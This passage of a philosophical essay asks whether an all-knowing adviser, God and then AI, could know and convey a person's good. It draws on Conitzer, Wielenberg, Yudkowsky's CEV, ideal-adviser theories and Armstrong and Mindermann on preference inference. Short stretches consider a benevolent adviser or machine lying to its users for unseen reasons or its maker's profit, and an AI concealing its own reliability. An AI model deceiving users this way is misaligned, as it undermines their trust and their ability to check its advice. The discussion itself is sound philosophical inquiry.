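Now suppose the farmer is sure the voice is God's and asks why he should sell. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter about AI far more intelligent than people, Conitzer approaches this problem by putting people in the superior position. He imagines humans who exist to serve ants and writes seven short memoirs for them, each set under a different arrangement.

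In the fourth memoir, the people are only allowed to give the ants information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but many ants still die because knowing where a predator is does not always help them avoid it. Then a fungus attacks the colonies. The people understand infectious disease but cannot explain it to the ants, who are helpless. Conitzer intends this to represent AI systems that are only allowed to answer questions.

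The ants lack the concept of infection, but that alone did not have to doom them. A man who has never heard of germs can still boil his drinking water if someone tells him to, because he needs to understand only the action, not the reason for it. Conitzer's fifth memoir shows the limits of such help. In it, people may act on what they know, but only in ways an ant would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the nest. This keeps some ants safe for a while. An antifungal treatment is beyond anything ants could understand, so the arrangement forbids it, and many colonies collapse.

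Instructions without reasons also leave a person stuck when circumstances change. The man who boils his water doesn't know whether to boil his milk, or whether snow is safe to eat, and must go back and ask.

The seventh memoir raises a doubt about what even God could know. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything people do. It decides that they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer is not sure that the Council's question means anything, since an ant able to grasp such an option would no longer be much like an ant. If the question is meaningless, there may also be no fact for even an all-knowing mentor to know about what the farmer would want in matters entirely beyond him. The mentor could still know what was good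 for the farmer, as long as that doesn't depend on what he would want.

The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superhuman AI would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could at best understand one after a lifetime of study, or as several generations could together. People could then still weigh in on decisions, with a lot of help. He doubts this, noting that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, nobody has a good intuitive understanding of it. Yet engineers use quantum theory to design computer chips, so people seem able to work with ideas they don't understand intuitively. The farmer has another advantage over the ants, because an all-knowing teacher would know which possible explanation was most likely to work for him, and if that one failed, no other would have succeeded.

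Lack of time can be as much of an obstacle as lack of ability. In a fable set in a medieval kingdom, the leading scholar comes to know everything. A merchant follows his recipe for a tonic that cures a deadly disease. When doctors come to learn how it works, the scholar talks about "germs" and "proteins", and most of them go home frustrated. A few stay for years, and some of those become good healers. The merchant then hires thousands of craftsmen to build a city of the future from the scholar's instructions.

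The fable has two endings. In one, parts wear out faster than the craftsmen can learn, each newcomer needs years to understand the half-built machines, and the work stops when the scholar dies. In the other, the city works perfectly, but nobody knows why. After the scholar dies, a guild maintains the city from his manuals and argues over passages that seem to contradict each other. Eventually the manuals become scripture and the guild becomes a church. The citizens live well for many generations, but they cannot improve anything.

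A reader of the fable objected that such a scholar might find it easier to teach the basic theories of nature than to dictate the design of every device, and that inventions like the tonic would spread on their own. That seems right if the pupils are patient. But the merchant wanted a city in his own lifetime, and most people with a perfect adviser would probably also ask for what they wanted before asking to learn physics.

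### Whether a good mentor might lie

Perhaps the mentor does give the farmer a reason he can follow: the river will flood his land in spring. An argument from the philosophy of religion suggests that the farmer still wouldn't know that this is true.

It grew out of the problem of evil. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe argued that some suffering, such as that of a fawn dying slowly after a forest fire, appears to serve no purpose, and that this is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that people are in no position to judge. God may have reasons that lie beyond human understanding, so the fact that nobody can see a reason is poor evidence that there isn't one. Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, turned this reply against belief in God's word. Applied to the mentor, his argument runs roughly as follows:

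1. We have no good grounds for thinking that the goods and evils we know of, and the connections we see between them, are representative of all there are.
2. So, whatever the mentor tells us, we cannot rule out that he has a good reason, beyond our understanding, for telling us something false.
3. If we cannot rule that out, we do not know a claim to be true when his word is our only ground for it.
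4. Therefore his word alone never gives us knowledge.

The conclusion applies only to claims that have no other support. The farmer can look for old flood marks on his barn, but he has no similar evidence to check if the mentor tells him about life after death.

Someone might deny the second step by arguing that a perfectly good being would never lie. Kant condemned lying in the strongest terms, and Descartes held that God could not intend to deceive without contradiction, a claim Wielenberg dismisses as mere assertion. Ordinary moral judgement is more lenient. Wielenberg cites the film *Life Is Beautiful*, in which a father persuades his small son that the concentration camp around them is an elaborate game. Few viewers blame the father, and the farmer understands far less of his mentor's situation than the boy does of his father's. Wielenberg also cites biblical passages in which God seems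 to deceive, including the command to Abraham, though scholars dispute how to read them.

McBrayer and Swenson, two defenders of sceptical theism, accept that God might lie. According to Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg’s Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson’s response* (2013), they reply that God would tell us only the truth, other things being equal, and that sceptical theism rules out only judgements about what he would do all things considered. But other things being equal, a good God would also have saved the fawn. If believers cannot tell whether other things are equal in the fawn's case, it is hard to see how they can tell when God speaks. Secular Frontier calls it inconsistent and partisan to be sceptical in one case and not the other.

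Segal argues in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) that Wielenberg's reasoning is less plausible than the sceptical theists' own, so they can keep theirs without accepting his. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* defends Wielenberg against both replies and adds two new arguments for his conclusion.

The third step can also be challenged, because people often learn from testimony without ruling out every motive for lying. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to the station learns the way, even though the stranger could be playing a joke. But the traveller has a rough idea of how rarely strangers lie about directions, while the farmer has no idea how often God finds it best to deceive people like him.

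This affects what the farmer should believe more than what he should do. If the mentor's good will is certain and he tells the farmer to sell, the farmer should sell, even if there will be no flood and he could never understand the real reason. The exception is when the mentor expects him to disobey and so recommends the opposite of what is best. A farmer who reliably follows advice can ignore that possibility.

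### Whether the advice is good because he gives it

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father and feels sure that piety requires it. Socrates asks him whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The farmer can likewise ask whether his mentor gives advice because it is good, or whether the advice is good because his mentor gives it.

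If the advice is good because God gives it, then calling the mentor good adds nothing to calling him God, and advice to burn down a neighbour's barn would be good too if he gave it. If God gives the advice because it is good, then he knows the standard of goodness perfectly but does not create it, and the farmer may be able to see some of it for himself. Kant's test requires this independent standard, since Abraham could not judge the command by the moral law if the command made the law.

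Many believers reject the choice because they hold that God and goodness are one thing, so it makes no sense to ask which comes first. This view saves the idea of a good God, but it doesn't give the farmer a way to recognise one.

Some advice does become good because someone gives it. If the mentor tells everyone in the valley to meet at the bridge at noon, going there is a good idea only because he said so. Similarly, an announcement that nobody will withdraw money can save a bank. But most advice is about things that don't depend on what anyone says, such as whether the farm will flood.

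In a story from the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and debate, rabbis overrule a voice they know is from heaven. They are arguing about whether an oven built from separate pieces, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says it cannot, and everyone else disagrees. He calls on a carob tree, a stream and the walls of the study house to prove him right. The tree leaps a hundred cubits, the stream runs backwards, and the walls begin to lean. Finally a voice from heaven announces that the law always agrees with Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua replies by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Another rabbi explains that God gave the law at Sinai and wrote in it that the majority decides. Later the prophet Elijah reports that God laughed and said, "My children have defeated me."

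The other rabbis claim that the decision belongs to them, under a procedure that God himself laid down, and that a correct opinion from heaven doesn't change that. They don't suspect that the voice is an illusion or that it might be lying, and they may even grant that Eliezer is right about the oven. In the terms of the first section, they let God advise but not rule.

The story works partly because so little is at stake. If the rabbis are wrong, some households lose the use of an oven. If the voice had told them that the study house was about to collapse, they would have been foolish to take a vote. The story also shows that a community can have every right to overrule a perfect adviser and still suffer for it. The rabbis burn everything that Eliezer had declared pure and banish him, and his grief brings disaster on the crops.

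### A life that is still his

Suppose, finally, that the farmer recognises the voice, understands and accepts what it tells him, and asks it about everything, including whom to marry, what to plant and what to say to his brother. Every answer is right, but he might still wonder whether his life is his own.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this worry in a series of essays about what would make a future with superhuman minds worth living in. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he imagines an AI that wants a man to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will make $999,750 on his own, so it gives him $250. The man earned 99.975 percent of the money, but his effort made no difference to the total, because if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given him the whole million. If the AI had instead given him a million dollars regardless of what he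 was going to do, he would have ended up with $1,999,750, and every dollar he earned would have added a dollar to the total. He would have received far more help, but more of the outcome would have been up to him.

A mentor who only talks can do the same thing. He knows how the farmer will respond to every possible piece of advice, so he can choose the advice that leads to the life he has in mind for the farmer, even though the farmer makes each decision himself.

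Yudkowsky also warns that people who believe help is completely reliable stop using their own strength. He considers having an AI hide how reliable it is, but rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do. He tentatively proposes a world with better rules, stable and clear enough for people to plan around, and no gods who step in case by case. He observes that people don't pray to gravity but learn how it works and build aeroplanes. A mentor could follow this model by teaching the farmer how soils and markets work and leaving the planting to him. One reader objected that the rules people would want might be so complicated that only something intelligent could apply them, which would bring back the meddling god.

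Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is about status as much as control. In C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, four children help to defeat a witch, but the lion Aslan does the important part and could have managed without them. Yudkowsky thinks Iain M. Banks's novels about a civilisation called the Culture have the same flaw. Its citizens are healthy, rich and free, but artificial Minds do everything important. He asks whether people wouldn't prefer the same life without the Minds if they could have it, and suggests that they might instead grow slowly towards that level of intelligence themselves. After reading Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Udell makes a similar point about learning in *David Udell's Shortform*. He says that studying from books in order to learn would be masochism if a benevolent god could put the knowledge painlessly into your head.

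Merely offering someone an option can harm them. Yudkowsky writes in *Devil's Offers* that when he was young, he thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He came to see this as a mistake, because it may give someone a dangerous power long before they could have reached it alone. A mentor who tells the farmer that something is possible makes this kind of offer, and the farmer cannot unlearn it.

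Yudkowsky's imagined readers take the opposite view, that all this is vanity. They accuse him of having a soul too small to bear anyone being better than he is, and add that nobody can remove the Minds and keep the wealth. The charge of vanity has force whenever the man's independence harms other people. If the farmer ignores the flood warning because he wants to direct his own life, his children are caught in the flood too. Most people would also think it silly for a patient to refuse a correct diagnosis so that he could work it out for himself.

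The worry about losing oneself has less force for the choices that people care most about making themselves. Where two lives are on a par, as may be true of the woman choosing between her promise and her work abroad, even a perfect mentor can't say which is better, so the farmer isn't refusing any advice when he decides alone. More generally, if steering his own life is part of what is good for the farmer, a mentor who is stipulated to know his interests and have good will takes this into account. Such a mentor would sometimes say less than he knows, or let the farmer make a bad bargain with his brother and learn from it. The worry therefore cannot count against this mentor, though it can count heavily against one who knows everything about farming but much less about the farmer.

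### From God to a machine

Some people already compare AI to God. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* warns that treating AI as a replacement for God is idolatry. In response, a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, told a New York Times reporter that AI "displaces God". In the Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Gregory Kaebnick tries out the comparison by adapting Plato's question, asking whether things would be good because AI chose them or whether AI would choose them because they were good.

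Kaebnick finds that the puzzle disappears for AI. It troubles believers because they cannot imagine God choosing what is bad, whereas anyone can imagine an AI doing so. Nothing becomes good because an AI chooses it, and nobody has shown that an AI would choose what is good. Enthusiasts might mean only that AI is unstoppable, in which case the sensible response might be to flee, or they might mean that whatever it does is bound to be wonderful, in which case people should prepare to welcome it. Kaebnick considers such blind acceptance dangerous and agrees with the Pope's call for regulation.

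The limits on understanding apply almost unchanged to a machine, and they become more serious as the machine becomes more capable. The problem of recognition changes, because the farmer could infer his mentor's good will once he knew the mentor was God, but a user can know exactly which model is answering her and which company runs it and still not know whether it has good will. Wielenberg's argument also gets stronger, because a machine might deceive her for a good reason that she cannot see or for a bad one, such as its maker's profit, and she could not tell which from the false sentence itself.

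Even a benevolent machine would have owners. In the fable of the all-knowing scholar, the king puts the scholar under house arrest and lets only approved visitors ask him questions. The scholar wishes everybody well, but the merchant gets rich because he is the one the king lets in.

Abraham heard one voice once and had a three-day journey to think about what it said. The user of a machine is better off in one respect, because engineers can put the same question to a thousand copies of it, change one detail at a time, and see whether the advice shifts when the machine's maker stands to gain.

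## What makes something good for a person

The thought experiment assumed that God knew what was good for the farmer. A machine would have to find this out, which it could do only if there were a fact to find. Philosophers call whatever is good for someone in itself "well-being". The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth isn't part of well-being because it is valuable only as a means to other things.

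### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three types, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes as now standard. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils their desires. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Suppose a retired surveyor asks how to spend the next ten years. He gets the most pleasure from an online card game. He most wants to map every footpath in his county, although the work bores him and hurts his knees. His daughter has offered him a room near his grandchildren, which he neither wants nor expects to enjoy. A hedonist adviser would recommend the card game, a desire theorist would recommend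 the mapping, and an adviser whose list put close relationships first would recommend the room.

Each account has a well-known difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests hedonism with a soul in heaven that must choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which offers faint pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure matters, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, but many people would refuse it however long it was. Objective-list theorists have to explain how something can be good for a person who doesn't care about it at all. Desire theorists face the problem that people often want things because they are mistaken about them.

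### A better-informed self

Suppose a thirsty man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. He wants to drink what is in the glass, but doing so would be terrible for him. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) describes a similar case, in which someone wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. A natural way to handle such cases is to count toward a person's good only the desires he would have if he knew all the facts.

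This repair goes too far. Someone who wants to see a film tonight would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and would not want to look. Ideal-adviser theorists therefore consider what the informed self would want *for* the uninformed one.

In the best-known version, Peter Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete factual knowledge, including vivid knowledge of himself, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He calls this idealized person A+. According to a passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, what is good for A depends on what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want". Railton's example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who longs for a glass of milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want water or clear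 soda instead.

This A+ starts from A's own character and advises A about A's own good, unlike the impartial observer that Firth described. He is a standard for judging a machine's advice, not a machine himself. The standard depends on the person, but the person can be wrong about it. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) similarly describes moral properties as objective though relational. Without some such gap between attitude and truth, people would be infallible about values and would gain nothing from reflecting on them, as *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2006) argues about morality.

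Atheist Ethicist (2016) points out that Lonnie's mistake appears to be about means. He wanted a drink that would make him feel better, and information only helped him identify it. The bleach case works the same way. Neither case shows that more information would improve what people want for its own sake, which is what the woman deciding about her marriage needs help with.

### Too many selves, and too many lives

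Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable and gave four objections. One is that a person has many informed selves. The woman's outlook at twenty-five differs from her outlook at sixty, so even if both selves learned every fact, the younger might recommend the work abroad and the older the marriage. Letting one of them decide seems arbitrary, and averaging their views requires a way to weigh them against each other. They may all agree once they know enough, but someone would have to show this.

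Defenders reply with a parliament of selves, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine would simulate many versions of the woman, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade votes. A version that cared intensely about one decision could use most of its influence on it. Yudkowsky thinks the only limit on the number of versions is how many the available computers can model.

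A parliament would produce an answer, but the answer would depend on its voting rules and on who had a seat. If most of the woman's possible lives would drive her mad, most members picked at random would be mad. That is a serious defect if the parliament is meant to define her good, but it matters less if a machine only uses the parliament to estimate her good, since an estimate can be useful without being exact.

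Another objection is that one mind may be unable to grasp what different lives are like. Sobel thinks that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person a worse judge of the next. In his later example, an adviser who had experienced a hundred possible first kisses could no longer know what any of them would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

*Against utilitarianism* summarises a reply by the philosopher Anton Tupa, who doubts that an adviser has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Yudkowsky adds that living a life can make someone a worse judge of it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason for giving it to him. He would rather model how his present values judge a future experience. This is persuasive about heroin but less so about a religious conversion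 or having a child, where a person's present values may keep her from seeing what is good about the other life.

Sobel considered a way for one adviser to live every life without bias. She would live the first, have her memory of it erased, live the second, and so on, then recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that the memories would return to someone very unlike the people who had formed them. A nun's devotion, for example, might look absurd to someone who also remembered forty years of gambling. He also thought that recovering so many lives might drive the adviser insane. Theorists could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could do so might be too unlike the original woman to speak for her.

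The parliament avoids both problems because each member lives only one life, but this means no member can compare her own life with all the others. Stephen Campbell, another philosopher discussed in *Against utilitarianism*, accepts rough comparisons. His adviser would compare lives two at a time and break ties with points, much as people rank ice-cream flavours without perfect precision. The essay itself rejects the demand that an ideal adviser never make a mistake, since any moral system can meet cases it can't settle.

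Sobel also worried more generally, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations theorists remove from the ideal self help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. For instance, a woman who can live only one life may treasure a marriage in a way that someone who remembers ten thousand marriages cannot. Rough comparison doesn't resolve this worry, because the adviser's comparisons might be precise and still not reflect what she values.

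The fourth and last objection is that the perfected self might think the actual self better off dead. People sometimes imagine surviving an accident with severe brain damage and feel that they would rather die. An adviser used to perfect knowledge might feel the same about an ordinary human life, and might recommend death because that life compares so poorly with her own, even if it isn't bad.

The parliament is little help here, since every member could share the feeling. Yudkowsky traces the feeling to a known human tendency to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. An adviser who evaluated outcomes in themselves, instead of as steps down from her own position, would not see ordinary life as a terrible loss. A reader of Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests giving the ideal self only knowledge and skills that the person could gain with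 enough time. She would then regard her actual self as misinformed, not as hopeless. Either change probably removes the recommendation to die, but this means the verdict depends heavily on how the theorist builds the adviser.

### Whether the advice would matter to her

Rosati (1995) raised a different doubt in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She holds that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, and an ideal adviser might care about other things. In a review, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If she lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate would not be moved by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

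Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. Someone can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person, but appreciating a life of sympathy requires a different character from appreciating a life of obtuseness. An adviser who could take on both characters might no longer have a settled personality on which to base a preference between the two lives.

Norlin replies that this counts only against advisers who know everything about the options. Theorists could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to the worry about authority by treating people's ideals as part of their motivation. If someone lacks empathy but wishes she had it, she already has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser. Rosati's objection still applies to someone without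 that wish.

Loeb's objections are more practical. A person would need many lifetimes to learn everything relevant to her choices. Theorists could limit the adviser to the science of the person's own day, but then what is good for people would change as science changed. Fresh fruit, for example, would not have been good for a sailor with scurvy until somebody discovered that it cured the disease. In reply, *Against utilitarianism* argues that a human being's limits need not apply to a sufficiently powerful mind. That answers the objection about time but strengthens Rosati's objection, because such a mind would be even less like the person it advises.

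Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's informed self can't sensibly want him to have a desire that it would be irrational for him to acquire, so its wishes for him are limited by what it could reliably convey to him. If Shemmer is right, what a person can understand affects what is good for him on Railton's theory, as well as whether he can use the advice.

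### Why the informed self has authority

Even if ideal advisers are possible, theorists need a reason for letting them decide what is good for people. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compares this with telling the time. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a well-maintained watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to check the battery.

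Improving a person's state of mind likewise makes sense if her good is an independent fact that she is trying to detect. But ideal-adviser theorists usually hold that her desires make things good for her. Enoch argues that they then have no reason to improve those desires, apart from wanting the theory to give more plausible answers. He considers the reply that people do trust well-informed desires more, but thinks this is because they assume there are independent values to discover. He allows that theorists could avoid the objection by saying openly that they are revising what people ordinarily mean by value.

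Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defended idealization, which he had attacked fifteen years earlier, though he still regarded some of the old objections as serious. His analogy is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure that toothpaste isn't affecting the first taste. They can do this without knowing the answer and without believing that one flavour is objectively best. They want her to grasp an independent fact, what each flavour tastes like, so that her liking can then determine which is best for her.

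Sobel thinks information plays the same role in choosing a life. Someone may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the two are incompatible. She is attracted to a marriage she has imagined, so in a sense she doesn't want the one she would get. Only a desire formed with an accurate picture of the option is really a desire for that option. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

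Sobel's answer seems to justify giving the ideal self accurate information about the options, but it doesn't justify the other improvements that theorists often add, such as calmness, empathy and consistency. Someone could have an accurate picture of a marriage and still not know whether to judge it when calm or when passionate.

### A self that is not finished

Some philosophers who find idealisation attractive have come to think it can't supply a complete standard. If the facts don't settle whether the woman's promise matters more than her work, she could know all of them and still not know which matters more. Her final view may also depend on the order in which she learns the facts. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists. The woman is generous, and she learns that the book would change her too. It is unclear whether her ideal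 self should have read it. Her opinion after reading it wouldn't settle the question, because she would say it had opened her eyes whether it had enlightened her or brainwashed her.

A person could use whichever method of reflection she already favours. But she may be torn between several, and this approach would treat her as infallible about methods, even though the reason for idealising was that people can be wrong about what they value. She could use the method her ideal self would favour, but she would first need a method for finding out who her ideal self is. Requiring that she approve of the method after using it doesn't help, because a process that brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips would also lead her to approve of that process.

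The ideal self may also be too strange to trust. It might need a brain the size of a galaxy to know everything relevant. Suppose it tells the woman to fill the world with tiny flickering mirrors instead of happy puppies, and can explain only that the mirrors are a little like happiness and a little like abstract jazz. The theory implies that the mirrors are what is good for her. Like Conitzer's ants, she can reasonably doubt that a mind developed so far beyond her own still represents her.

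Despite these problems, many different ways of idealising someone could still agree on some things. Hardly any plausible version of the woman, for example, would want to spend her life eating bricks. If the different versions agree in rejecting a plan, that is good evidence against it. Some philosophers conclude that she has to create part of the answer herself when the versions disagree.

They argue that someone who always defers to an ideal self never gets to decide anything. Suppose the woman's rule is to do whatever she would do if she had full information, and one day she gets full information. Following the rule then means doing whatever she is going to do, so it gives her no guidance. At some point she has to commit to one life, and the commitment helps make it the right life for her. A person can also reject an ideal self. A man who feared that his own might turn out like Voldemort,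 the villain of the Harry Potter books, would be free to ignore its wishes.

One objection is that a choice that can't be mistaken looks arbitrary. Defenders answer that people care which option they choose in such cases, unlike when they pick one of two identical tins of soup, but they admit that they haven't fully explained the difference. If they are right, part of what is good for the woman doesn't exist yet when she asks for advice. As with lives that are on a par, a perfect adviser could rule out the bad plans and leave the choice among the rest to her. Even then, the order in which it described the women she might become could influence which one she became.

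### From one person to humanity

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the wishes of everyone alive, and called the result coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). As Arbital describes it, an extremely advanced AI would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

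A small-scale example of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is bringing a friend lemonade when he asks for orange juice and the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You expect that he would ask for lemonade if he knew there was no orange juice. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a goal for an AI that acts on its own, which would make the AI a ruler. An adviser could instead use CEV to estimate people's interests and then make recommendations.

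The coherence requirement means that the AI should act only where people would largely agree. If nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the former and not interfere with the latter. If it found no agreement on anything, even the paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect that its designers had chosen a bad method of extrapolation. They could try another, but he warns that if they needed a dozen attempts, the method that finally seemed to work would probably be the first whose remaining flaws they had failed to notice.

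He also hopes that people could agree on CEV before they know its results. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron would each object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but both might accept an AI that worked out the mass from evidence. The comparison is weaker for values, because the scientists both believe there is one correct mass. People who expect their extrapolated wishes to conflict have less reason to accept the result, though they may still prefer CEV to a fight over whose wishes the AI obeys.

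A group's choices can be inconsistent even when each person's interests are clear. Suppose the ministers are choosing between the dam, a power cable from the neighbouring country, and building nothing. Suppose also that only three people are affected, and that the adviser knows exactly how good each option is for each of them. The villager would lose her home to the dam. The taxpayer would do best if nothing were built, because that avoids any spending, and worst with the cable, because it would mean depending on foreign power. The factory owner needs electricity and would get it most cheaply from the dam.

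| | Villager | Taxpayer | Factory owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Nothing | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Dam | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

If we count only how each person ranks the options, the majority's ranking is circular. The villager and the factory owner do better with the cable than with nothing, so the cable beats doing nothing by two to one. The villager and the taxpayer do better with nothing than with the dam, so doing nothing beats the dam. The taxpayer and the factory owner do better with the dam than with the cable, so the dam beats the cable. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority rankings can be circular in this way.

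Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the ministers first compare the cable with doing nothing and then compare the winner with the dam, they will build the dam. If they start with doing nothing against the dam, they will end up with the cable. An adviser could truthfully tell them that most people would be better off with the dam than with the cable, but could support either of the other options with an equally true statement. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule based only on rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and giving nobody the power of a dictator.

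One person's preferences can run in a circle too. Arbital considers somebody who would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. It seems that a friend could still help him by offering all three at once, working out which he would enjoy most, or letting him choose and just making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. The ministers could also ask everyone to consider all three options together, but the three people would still want different things.

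Adding up the strength of people's interests breaks the circle, and the totals in the table favour the cable by a wide margin. CEV works more like this than like a majority vote. In Arbital's description, a few people's strong wishes can outweigh many people's weak ones, so a minority that cared deeply about animals could protect them if everybody else was nearly indifferent.

However, the totals are meaningful only if one point stands for the same amount of good in every column. Suppose each of the factory owner's points should count for five of anyone else's. The dam would then score 50 and the cable 49. Both sets of totals fit each person's own ranking, and the relative sizes of the gaps within it, equally well. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about how one person's good compares with another's. If there isn't, even an adviser who knew everything about each person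 separately could not discover the right multiplier, and somebody would have to choose one.

The phrase "the interests of humanity" is therefore clear in some cases and incomplete in others. All three people would suffer if the dam collapsed or if a war destroyed the country, so an adviser could say without qualification that preventing these things was in everyone's interest. Goldhaber's hope that advisers could rally humanity against a catastrophe relies on such a case. When interests conflict, an adviser who calls one option best for humanity has applied a rule for weighing people against one another, and should tell people which rule.

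Bargaining between people has its own dangers. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing one in a version of Bostrom's parliament where, if talks fail, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and everyone else values heaven at 1 and hell at −100. For everyone else, the expected value of the lottery for dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better by accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1 percent could demand almost everything in return for not holding the lottery. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point.

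He also considers the possibility that most people would still be selfish after extrapolation and would happily own artificial people as slaves. His tentative safeguard is to extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to building the AI and let them approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to disregard everyone else if they had the power. This might prevent a horrific outcome, but it gives the builders a veto over everyone else.

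Another problem is whose wishes to count. Yudkowsky would include everyone now alive, even infants and people who have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. He reasons that if people ought to care about animals, people's extrapolated wishes will already reflect that. A critic on Arbital finds this boundary no more obvious than several others. Someone with many children might want future generations to count, and a rich person might want votes to be weighted by present influence. The critic adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, although the proposal is meant to give people like them a reason to cooperate.

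## Whether a machine could know human interests

Even if there are facts about what is good for each person, a machine would need evidence of them. It could watch what people choose, listen to what they say, measure how they feel, or build a model of each person and query it instead of the person.

### What choices reveal

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. AI researchers have turned this idea into a method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers which goals would explain them. The program has to assume how goals lead to actions, usually that people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes make mistakes. In the most common formula, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's value to the person and β measures how reliably he chooses well. If a man values wine one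 unit more than water and β is 2, he chooses wine e² (about 7.4) times as often as water, or 88 percent of the time.

Under this model, a man who drinks wine every evening must like it very much. If he is an alcoholic who wishes he could stop, that conclusion is false, yet the program assigns it a higher probability with each glass he drinks.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a program could learn about people's preferences without assuming that they choose well. They described a person as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation by how much he wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all his good sense, biases and bad habits. The program can observe only the behaviour. To give it the best chance, they assumed that it already knew what the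 person would do in every situation.

Take a man who always chooses wine when a waiter offers him wine or water. At least three accounts of him fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What he takes | What a helpful waiter would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Takes what he wants most | Wine | Wine |
| Water | Takes what he wants least | Wine | Water |
| Neither | Takes wine out of habit | Wine | Either |

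Any set of wants can be shown to fit everything the man does, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores those wants and produces exactly his behaviour. Watching him for longer doesn't help. If he takes water on nights when he has to drive, the first account still fits if we add that he wants to get home safely. The second still fits if we add that on those nights he wants wine and, as usual, takes what he wants least.

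The three accounts agree about what the man will do but lead to different advice, so the choice between them matters to an adviser. In physics, such a choice hardly matters. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the result, observes that people there can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest account, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the data, doesn't solve the problem. They measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The man's behaviour can be calculated in one short step from any account that fits, so no such account can be much simpler than a plain description of the behaviour. A few lines of code can turn that description into a useless account, such as "he wants nothing and just does these things"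 or "he wants to do exactly what he does", so the useless accounts are about as simple as an account can be.

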